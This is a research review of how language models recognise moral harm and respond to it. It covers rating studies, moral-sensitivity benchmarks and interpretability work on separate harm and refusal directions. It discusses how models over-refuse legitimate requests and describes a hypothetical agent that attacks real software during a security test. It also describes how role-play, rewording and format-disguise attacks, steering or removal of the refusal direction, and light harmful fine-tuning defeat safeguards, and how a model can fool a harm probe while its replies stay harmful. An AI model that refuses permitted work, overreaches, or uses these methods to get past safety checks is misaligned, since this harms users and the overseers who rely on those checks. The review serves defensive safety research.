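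The error formula also limits where an orientation gap can appear. When a judge's direction is at right angles to the human one, the error is at least a/√6, where a is the length of the human vector. The error can then be small only if the human vector is short, meaning the six axes hardly predict people's ratings for that group. For example, if the human weights are (0.06, 0.03, 0, 0, 0, 0) and judge B again gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0), its orientation score is still 0.5, but its error drops to 0.05.

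With a human vector that short, a few different ratings could change its direction completely. Political comments may be especially prone to this, because ratings from people with opposing views could cancel out in the average. So some orientation gaps may reflect disagreement among people more than something the judge misses. Chun's advice to audit judges group by group is still sensible, because a good median can also hide real failures.

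Chun acknowledges that the data are in English and cover only hate speech, that the human weights reflect these particular raters and not a universal moral standard, and that the study is observational. A judge with low orientation might occasionally make the better moral judgement. Chun also describes the six axes as a way to probe the meaning of text, not a validated psychological scale, and gives an average correlation of 0.44, apparently among the axes. If the axes overlap that much, a judge that relies on equality where people rely on care could produce ratings similar to theirs from quite different weights.

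### A stricter comparison on the same collection

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models the same ten questions that people had answered. They also put comments, questions and raters on a common scale, using

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

pₖ is the probability that a rater picks answer k, where a higher k means a more hateful answer. θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's threshold, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k. A rater with a lower α gives hateful answers more readily. The equation separates how a rater orders comments from how readily the rater reacts to all of them, which is roughly what Chun wanted to do.

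The models ranked comments in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but all nine had lower thresholds than the median person. If that were the only difference, they would resemble judge A, and one adjustment to each model would make its judgments match people's.

The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide. In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people thought this was dehumanising, compared with 22% of models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of models.

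Thresholds also depended on the target group. All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful than their general thresholds predicted, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. This makes Chun's remedy for a calibration gap harder to apply, because an adjustment that corrects a judge on average could make its scores worse for a particular group. Developers would have to adjust by question and by group.

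These results are better evidence than Chun's slopes that a model can rank comments much as people do and still react more or less strongly. They also resemble the pattern that defenders of joint learning predict, in which a model overreacts to mild cases and underreacts to serious ones. But Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the models take the more extreme questions literally. A model that answers that a violent comment doesn't call for mass killing may have understood the question differently from human raters, rather than recognised a harm and reacted weakly to it.

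The study also found that reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models noticeably less likely to give hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next answer fell by nearly half. Question order is morally irrelevant, so this meets the definition of a brittle value, at least for these models. The five more capable models showed no significant change.

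Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. The trend may not hold for other moral subjects. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative human sample and found that the models relied on different moral foundations than people did, and that more capable models differed more.

### The untested explanation

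Chun attributes the contrast to judges learning concern and strength in separate training stages. But the study didn't compare any model with its untuned version. Even if judges separate the two parts more than people do, the reason could be the pretraining text, the tuning or the way the prompt asked for a score.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, each with and without post-training. It found that an organised set of moral concepts had already formed in pretraining, as Chun assumes, but that post-training then rearranged part of it. This doesn't fit such a neat division between the two stages, because post-training changed how the models represented moral concerns, whatever it also did to their strength.

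*Value Drifts* (2025) traced the values that models express during post-training and found that training on example replies largely set them. Preference tuning on widely used datasets then changed them very little, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values. This supports Chun's view that more preference tuning won't close an orientation gap, but only for datasets of that kind. When the researchers made the values in the two replies differ more, preference tuning did shift the model. The values a model expresses are also different from how severely it rates a comment, so post-training could still affect the strength of its response differently.

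*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (2026), which is closer to Chun's material, compares how well safety-tuned and "uncensored" models detect hate speech. The uncensored models did worse and were more easily swayed when given an ideological persona. This suggests that tuning can make judgements more stable, but the paper cautions against attributing the difference to safety training alone.

### A decisive comparison

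A better test would compare the same model after pretraining, after training on example replies and after preference tuning. Models that have only been pretrained follow instructions poorly, so researchers could give every version the same few scored examples and record the probability it assigns to each score. Human raters would need to answer the same question on the same scale, and to rate enough comments for researchers to estimate their weights about as precisely as the models'.

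The test also needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on direction. One option is the logarithm of b/a, where b is the length of the judge's vector and a is the length of the human one. It is zero when the strengths match. Judges A and B in the earlier example have almost the same calibration error, but A scores 0.69 because it responds twice as strongly as people, and B scores −1.90 because it barely responds.

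Even this would compare only average strength. The most direct way to test coupling is to change the severity of the harm and little else. Researchers could write sets of similarly worded comments about the same group, progressing from an insult to a threat to a call for killing. They would also need versions with different wording but the same severity, to check that the scores don't change.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built such material carefully in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 that at least four annotators read as intended. They fixed their analysis before showing any of the new pairs to a model, then tested seven models before and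 after tuning. They were studying whether models have separate machinery for moral judgement, but the same precautions would suit a test of coupling.

If Chun's explanation is right, a model's scores before preference tuning should follow the severity of the comments about as closely as people's scores do, and less closely after tuning. If the scores were already out of proportion after pretraining, the cause would more likely be the pretraining text or the way researchers asked for the scores. If preference tuning brought the scores closer to the comments' severity, learning strength at a later stage would have improved the coupling.

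## Whether models notice what matters, weigh it well and act on it

Chun's judges rated comments that someone had already picked out. A model that reads a company's meeting transcripts has a harder job, because it must find the mockery among budget figures and small talk, decide how serious it is, and then flag it. Several research groups have tested these abilities separately.

### Noticing

In 2025, Kilov and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to analyse short moral cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, reached an overall judgement, and named any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

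The 12 cases in this first experiment came from published research. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill, and four did better at noticing what mattered. The differences were modest. GPT-4o was the best at noticing, with a score equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

For a second experiment, with 586 new assessors, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at noticing, and two of those also did worse at weighting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest at noticing, from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. GPT-4o and two others stayed level with people, and all six were still as good as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

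Poor noticing is a fault of salience, and it would make a model act badly even if the model reacted well to what it did notice. The drop in weighting may have the same cause, because each model weighted its own list. A model that left the humiliation off its list couldn't divide the 100 points correctly. Kilov and colleagues accept that their design couldn't show how the skills are related.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. They also included answers from professional philosophers, which the assessors rated no higher than the public's. Lazar, who worked on the study, has since called its dataset tiny and says an answer's length and style often sway human raters.

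His group therefore built a larger test that needs no human raters. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 cases and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the relevant features of a case, first without and then with an added distraction, such as an emotional anecdote, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Another network turned the features into numbers that reflect their meaning, so the researchers could measure how similar the two lists were.

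A score of 1 means the two lists have the same meaning. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. Distractions often changed how many features a model named, but mostly didn't change what those features were about. A much smaller model scored far lower, sometimes no higher than lists from unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

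Better models probably explain part of the improvement since 2025, but the two tests also measure different things. The earlier test compared a model's answer with a person's, while the later one compares a model with itself, so a model that overlooks the humiliation every time gets a high score. In 2025 the researchers also removed morally loaded language from the cases, whereas in 2026 they used a dictionary of moral words to select the cases that expressed their moral themes most clearly. A model that relied on vocabulary could do well on those cases and still miss a harm described blandly.

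The similarity score could also stay high when a model omits an important feature. It matches each feature in one list with its closest counterpart in the other, then averages the results. Suppose a model lists five features, and its second list repeats four of them word for word but omits the humiliation, whose closest match in that list scores 0.6. The average is 0.92, higher than any of the eight models achieved. Kilov and colleagues say that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

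Models can also consistently pick different features from the ones people pick. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 moral questions and compared their verdicts and, for many of the questions, the grounds they chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88% or 89% of the time, but often on different grounds. In one question, a driver who is supposed to pay a toll offers the excuse that the car is stolen. The three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people thought it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. The models had noticed the theft but not how it bore on the question. People often chose different moral principles from one another too, so a model that differs from them isn't necessarily mistaken.

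Distractions can change a model's moral verdict as well as the features it lists. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral questions. Some of the stories were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. When a question had a clearly better answer, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model less likely to choose it by an average of 30 percentage points. They also made a small Gemma model 48 points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

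These small models clearly have brittle values, though the mood of the story wasn't always the cause. On the questions with a clearly better answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing it by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story, whatever its mood.

The 2026 benchmark used the same stories and found that models' lists of features stayed stable. If a single model kept naming the same features while its verdict changed, the fault would have to lie in a later step than noticing. Neither study tested whether this happens. Shaw and colleagues mostly used models with three or four billion weights and found smaller effects in GPT-4.1, while Kilov and colleagues tested newer and mostly much larger models and asked only for features. Asking the same models for both features and verdicts would be easy and would help show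 where the fault lies.

### Weighing

If a model has noticed what makes an option good or bad, its preference should get stronger as that feature increases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step has more of whatever makes the option attractive. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a symptom to one that cures the disease. They had models choose between every step and each of 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often with each step up. The table gives the percentage of seven-step sequences in which the model never chose a higher step less often than the one below it.

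| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the expected one about 97% of the time, according to Lazar. But how strongly they favoured a step over something else often didn't follow the order of the steps. This resembles the prediction that a model's reactions will be out of proportion to its own ranking of severity.

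The test is strict, since a fall from ten wins in 20 to nine counts as a failure. But a model that never chooses any step of the ladder passes, because it has no reversals. If reasoning makes models more decisive, it could raise their scores partly in this way. The statements also cover many subjects besides morality, so models may have a general weakness in turning rankings into choices. That would make the results poor evidence that the weakness comes from learning moral concern and strength separately. The improvement with reasoning fits Millière's view that models lack deliberation.

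Another test of weighing is whether a model's reactions change with context as people's do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They also tried versions that spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. With these changes, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The models that had followed rules most strictly in the plain versions shifted about as much as the others.

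The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the victims were family, by 12 points, and least when the benefits were spelled out, by 8. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. Models that agreed with people about the plain dilemmas didn't reliably shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the plain dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older and smaller model, on 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three changes.

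Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two kinds of agreement are "largely detached", which would mean that a model can learn people's verdicts without learning what makes them react more strongly. But their survey is too small to establish this. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version if they were split evenly. Chance would then typically move the measured human shift on a dilemma by 11 or 12 points, about as much as the average shift. Because the human figures are so noisy, even a model that reacted exactly as people do might show only a modest correlation with them.

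It's also doubtful that models should copy these shifts. A stranger held hostage matters as much to their family as a relative would to ours, and a vivid description of suffering may not tell the reader about any further harm. Bloom would regard both shifts as examples of empathy's bias. A model whose judgments didn't shift in these ways might weigh the harm better than people do. Sauter and Schirmer also turned the sensitivity up and down in one small Llama model by changing its activations, so developers may be able to choose how sensitive their models are.

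Real cases usually involve several considerations at once. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, describing each person first by one act and then by two. They converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. The sum of the ratings for two separate acts explained 73% of the variation in ratings of people described by both. This suggests that models give an act mostly the same weight when it appears alongside another.

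The main exception was that the models gave extra weight to extreme acts. A person with one heroic act and one minor wrong outranked a person with two minor good deeds by an average of 35 points, even though the separate ratings added up to almost the same total. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons. All ten models showed it, while 25 people given similar comparisons were divided. Psychologists have found that people also give extra weight to extreme behaviour, and a consistent preference like this isn't brittle. These results are compatible with the reversals on the ladders, because a model can get the broad pattern right and still make many small errors.

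### Acting

Sometimes a model has a good reason not to act on a moral judgement. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. The models held that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (average scores of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose to allocate it at random.

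The models also said that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of past behaviour, and reasoning beforehand tended to widen the gap between their judgements and responses. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable moral commitment. That seems right, because someone can think a smoker is responsible for smoking and still think that hospitals shouldn't punish people for it. The gap looks like a missing link between judgement and response, but to find one, researchers need cases where a model's own reasons favour one response and it gives another.

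Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help evading rules. They generated 1,290 cases, including a control group with fair rules. In the rest, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was unjust or absurd, had been applied unfairly, or deserved an exception. One user, for instance, was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. An AI screener rejected any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule.

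Across 18 model set-ups, the models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of requests to evade fair ones. Whether the rule was fair made some difference, but the models still refused or sidestepped three-quarters of the requests about bad rules. The danger of the information explains only part of this, because the models still turned down 59.6% of requests where helping required no independently dangerous knowledge.

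The models considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, but this was only weakly related to whether they helped. The published figures imply that they considered it in about 61% of the replies that helped and 56.5% of those that didn't. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from models' ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

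The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A reply counted as considering the question even if it decided that the rule was fine, and the AI judge gave models credit for this more often than human reviewers did. Replies that offered sympathy and a legal alternative, such as a formal complaint, counted as failing to help, although the alternative is sometimes the better option.

Differences between the models suggest that post-training is responsible. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8% to 11% of requests to evade bad rules, and in the standard version, reasoning made almost no difference. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. Claude and Gemini models were the best at telling bad rules from fair ones. Lazar suspects that GPT's refusals come from OpenAI's model spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, which he thinks make models too deferential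 to authority.

If he is right, the GPT-5.4 models show weak coupling, because their response barely depends on how they judge the rule. But separate learning needn't be the cause. The models may have learned a general policy against helping people break rules, which outweighs their judgement of a particular rule. OpenAI could test this by changing the guidelines and retraining the models on them. If the models then helped the journalist but still refused people who wanted to evade fair rules, the policy would have been the problem.

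It would be more worrying if a model didn't hold back when it should. Suppose a company asks a model to test the security of a practice system, and the model attacks someone's real software instead. When the company reruns the task and tells the model that the target belongs to a real person uninvolved in the test, the model attacks just as often. Yet when asked about the same attack in a separate conversation, the model says it would be harmful.

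Behaviour like this would be stronger evidence of a missing link than the refusals are. Smith's account of good people implies that they should change what they do when they learn a new fact about who will be hurt. The model in this example has learned such a fact, and its answer in the separate conversation suggests that it can tell why the fact matters.

There would still be other explanations. The model may have failed to notice the harm during a long technical task, even though it gives the right answer when a question draws its attention to harm. It may have thought the scenario was staged, which would give it little reason to spare a target it was told was real. Or it may have recognised the harm but given more weight to finishing the task, as Millière's account of conflicting norms would suggest.

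Investigators could narrow this down by pausing the model just before an attack and asking whether the target is real and what the attack would do to them. If it answered correctly and attacked anyway, it would be much less likely that the model had overlooked the harm or doubted that the target was real. If the question made attacks rarer, the model had probably not been considering the harm. They could also use a probe to check, without prompting the model, whether its activations carried that information while it was preparing the attack.

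## How recognising harm and refusing it come apart inside a model, and what joining them does

Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it recognises a harm and helps anyway. Most of this work studies refusals in fairly small open models, because anyone can read and change their activations. Refusal is easy to observe, but it is a crude measure of moral intensity because it is nearly a yes-or-no response and is a behaviour rather than an emotion.

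The right repair depends on whether a model that fails to refuse still recognises the harm. If it does, developers need to fix the link between recognising and refusing; if not, they need more or better safety data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because the model gives the same harmful reply in both.

### Reading harm and refusal at different points

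A chat template adds a few tokens after each user request to mark where the request ends and the model's reply begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing. The tokens themselves contain no information about harm, so the model seemed to use their positions to turn what it had read into a refusal.

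The researchers therefore recorded activations at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the template. They sorted plainly worded requests by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The model's mistakes were the informative cases because they could fall into either cluster.

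| Mistake | Closest cluster at the end of the request | Closest cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmful request | Harmful requests it refuses | Harmless requests it answers |
| The model refuses a harmless request | Harmless requests it answers | Harmful requests it refuses |

At the last token of a request, a model's activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, but by the end of the chat template that follows, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake, accepting a harmful request and refusing a harmless one, clustered by harm in every model they tested.

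Another possible explanation for these clusters is that the activations at the end of the template still represent harm, but wrongly, and the model refuses harmless requests because it misclassifies them as harmful. To rule this out, the researchers had to change the activations.

### The reversed question

They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse it, so they couldn't tell from refusals alone what each direction represents.

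Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking the model whether a request could cause harm and telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual connection between harm and words of refusal, since a model that recognises harm should now answer with a word of agreement.

When the request was for help making a cake, the model answered "No", meaning that the request was not harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so it changed how the model judged the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it mostly made the model produce words of refusal without changing that judgement.

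When given a request for help making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but so did adding the refusal direction. This is a weakness in the test, because the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever it has judged, and so could hide a change in the judgement. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid the problem. The test is more convincing about the harmfulness direction, because a direction that only represented refusal would not make a model say "Certainly".

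Later causal evidence is better for some models than for others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that included a random direction of the same size for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. If so, suppressing refusal in one category may weaken it in many others, even though the model still represents each kind of harm separately.

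### An alarm that outlasts the refusal

When attacks succeeded, the refusal signal was generally weak, but for some kinds of attack the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues also report that tuning a model to accept harmful requests leaves its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so the model still represents a request as harmful while helping with it.

They used this signal to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall closest to. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of the harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model tuned as a safety filter, identified 17.8%. The 75% was one of Latent Guard's best results, and across all the attacks Latent Guard was roughly as good as Llama Guard 3 or somewhat better. The detector in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), which combines signals from several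 layers, outperformed open safety filters while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

People who favour joint learning can say these results show that the link between recognition and refusal is the weak point, as they predicted. Those who favour separate parts can reply that the harm signal survived because it was separate, and that tuning the model to comply might have destroyed both recognition and refusal if they had been a single mechanism.

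The surviving signal may be less useful than Latent Guard's results suggest. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 methods for detecting harmful requests from a model's activations, each limited to flagging harmless requests no more often than the model refused them. Methods with little connection to the model's decision to refuse caught at most about 3 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did, while those more closely tied to that decision caught 4 to 10 points more. Among methods not designed to measure refusal, the rank correlation between closeness to the decision and improvement over the model's refusals was 0.83.

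The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different requests. Latent Guard's 75% comes only from requests the model had failed to refuse. A company wants to know how many more harmful requests a detector would catch across all its traffic without blocking more harmless ones. Readings of how close the model came to refusing seem most useful for that purpose.

A harm signal can also reflect vocabulary more than understanding. According to *harmfulness directions in olmo*, even near the start of pretraining, when the network had learned almost nothing, probes scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one about 90% of the time. This is probably because harmful requests contain telltale words. Latent Guard's success with persuasive requests suggests that it detects more than such words, but accurately separating ordinary harmful and harmless requests is weak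 evidence that a model understands harm.

### When the refusal appears in training

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms the activations at a single token. The researchers trained probes to detect harm from each part's output and measured how far each part shifted the model towards words of refusal and away from words of compliance.

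Harm was already readable before post-training, especially from the attention parts of early layers, and post-training didn't systematically make it easier to read. But in all 18 pairs, post-training increased how much more the MLP parts pushed towards refusal on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This push also moved later in the network, with the median share from the last quarter of the layers rising from 23% to 64%.

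In six models that can reason before answering, harm could be detected inside the model throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only as the answer began. This fits the earlier finding that safety tuning mostly changes the first few words of a reply.

Weng and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly strengthens refusal, not recognition. The claim that it strengthens refusal is well supported. It is less certain that recognition changes little, because a probe that already scores highly on a randomly initialised network can't improve much, even if the model comes to understand harm far better. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights to stop harmful output did less damage to general ability in tuned models than in pretrained ones, which suggests that post-training also reorganises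 how a model represents harm. After supervised fine-tuning alone, however, most of that difference seemed to depend on refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson followed the development of OLMo-3, a model whose makers have released versions from many stages of training. A small set of directions for moral content formed during pretraining. Its cosine with the fully trained version was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Training on example replies then rotated these directions by about 40 degrees, and later tuning hardly moved them. By contrast, the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so OLMo-3 acquired most of it in post-training.

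He then tested how much refusal depends on this moral content. He took pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied part of the activations from one to the other. Copying three directions of moral content shifted the model's moral judgement 46% as much as copying everything did, and its refusal 27% as much. With 16 directions, the figures were 66% for judgement and 24% for refusal. OLMo-3's refusals seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong.

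This result is close to what defenders of joint learning would expect, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for the main difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 also rarely refused even the worst requests in a related test of harmful intentions.

The result was very different in Llama-3.1-8B, where copying moral content affected refusals about as much as judgements (85% and 79%). Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction left moral judgement nearly intact.

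Zhong and Li removed nearly all of Llama's refusals by adding a compliant persona to its activations, even though Llama's refusal was more broadly linked to its moral knowledge. Tying refusal to more of a model's moral knowledge may therefore do little to prevent its suppression, though it may make refusal harder to remove without side effects.

### Training both signals to be active together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to directly strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing it. They first looked at three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play attacks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Attacks that disguised the request in another format suppressed both.

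The reworded requests don't fit a simple account in which recognising harm produces a refusal signal and that signal produces a refusal. The model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so either the signal was too weak or something later in the network overrode it.

With role-play and rewording, both signals became strong once the model had begun to write the harmful answer, but by then it was usually too late to change course. Chua and colleagues therefore trained the model on activations from the request and from the start of the reply. Let p_h be the cosine between the activations at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the cosine between those at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

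L = max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r),

where m is a target of 0.5. For a harmless request it is

L = max(0, p_h) + max(0, p_r).

The same penalties apply to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and penalise changes to its predictions on harmless ones. The training adjusts a set of added weights about 1% the size of the original model and recalculates the directions every 200 steps.

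HARC stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling", but its penalty adds separate terms for recognising harm and refusing it. If the cosines for recognition (p_h) and refusal (p_r) are both 0.1 on a harmful request, the penalty is 0.8. Raising p_r to 0.5 lowers the penalty by 0.4, whether or not the model recognises the harm any better. The training therefore encourages both signals to be active on the same requests, without requiring refusal to depend on recognition. A term such as max(0, p_h − p_r) would come closer to requiring that dependence, because it would penalise the model whenever recognition was stronger than refusal.

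The target is also the same for every harmful request, so a model gets no reward for responding more strongly to a plan for mass poisoning than to a request for help with petty fraud. HARC could teach a model to refuse what it recognises as harmful, but not to respond in proportion to the harm.

Even so, the results were good. In the table, the attack score is an average over four kinds of attack. Safe refusals are the share of requests refused on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

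| Model | Attack score before | Attack score after | Safe refusals before | Safe refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The attack score that Chua and colleagues call a success rate is a rescaled rating. Another model rated each reply from 1, for declining, to 5, for complying fully, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1. For the smaller Llama model, the average rating fell from about 2.7 to 1.4.

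Over-refusal fell in the two smaller models but rose in the larger ones. On a second set of requests, the larger Qwen model's refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. HARC may need adjusting for larger models, which had less over-refusal to begin with.

The researchers trained versions of the smaller models without the coupling terms to see what those terms contributed. These comparisons used three of the four attacks. Llama trained on written refusals alone had an attack score of 0.180 but refused 23.9% of safe requests. Adding the penalty for changing predictions on harmless requests cut refusals of safe requests to 6.5%, but the attack score rose to 0.233. Adding the coupling terms then lowered these refusals to 3.5% and the attack score to 0.120. So the penalty accounted for most of the drop in over-refusal, and the coupling terms roughly halved the attack score. The pattern in Qwen was similar.

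These comparisons don't include a version that strengthened only the refusal signal. Such a version might have done just as well, in which case the benefit would have come from stronger refusal and not from joining refusal to recognition.

HARC was much less effective against requests disguised in another format, lowering their attack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.417 to 0.340 in the smaller Qwen model. These requests barely activated the harmfulness direction, so there was little recognition of harm to strengthen. This is a failure of salience, which better coupling can't fix. Chua and colleagues suggest including such requests when computing the directions.

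HARC's training was also easy to reverse. In the smaller Llama model, further tuning on about 160 harmful examples roughly restored the original behaviour, much as it did for a model trained only on written refusals. Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's activations more broadly, took about 400 to reverse. Chua and colleagues think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space, which they think is also why it does little damage to other abilities. They didn't test it against attackers who know how it works.

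Training on internal signals also risks teaching a model to satisfy the measurement without changing its behaviour. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes models trained to avoid setting off a fixed harm probe. They learned to shift their activations to the safe side of the probe's threshold, but their replies remained mostly harmful, and the activations still contained the information about harm. Recalculating the directions during training, as HARC does, may make this harder.

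### Making refusal depend on the safety judgement

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the model's weights instead of training it further. At each layer, they found one direction that separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and another, nearly at right angles to the first, that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. Earlier methods made the answer signal stronger or weaker for all requests, so reducing harmful answers usually meant refusing more harmless requests. LLM-VA aligns the two directions so that whether the model answers a request depends on whether it classifies the request as safe.

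It does this with the smallest change to the weights that produces the desired alignment. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and engineers want a particular input u to produce the output t instead of Wu. The smallest edit that achieves this is

ΔW = (t − Wu)uᵀ / |u|².

For any other input x, the output changes by (t − Wu)(u·x)/|u|². If u represents safety and t contains more of the answer signal than Wu does, the edit pushes the model more strongly towards answering when the request appears safer. The output doesn't change for inputs at right angles to u. This kind of edit is closer than HARC's penalty to what this report calls coupling, because the response can vary with what the model has detected.

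*LLM-VA* reports that across 12 models, its method raised a score combining the two kinds of error from 0.56 to 0.77 on average, where 1 is perfect. Attack success fell by 18.5% and over-refusal by 22%, and the models kept about 96% of their general usefulness. The method had the best combined score on eight of the models. Its effect depended on each model's original weakness. On Mistral-v0.3-7B, 81% of attacks succeeded but only 29% of harmless requests were refused, and the edit mostly reduced the successful attacks.

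Both kinds of error fell together, which is good evidence that a poor link between recognising harm and refusing it was part of the problem. If the models had just been too lenient or too strict, correcting one kind of error would probably have made the other worse. But LLM-VA also makes a model's behaviour depend more on its judgement of whether a request is safe. If a disguise makes a dangerous request look safe, the edited model may be more likely to answer it.

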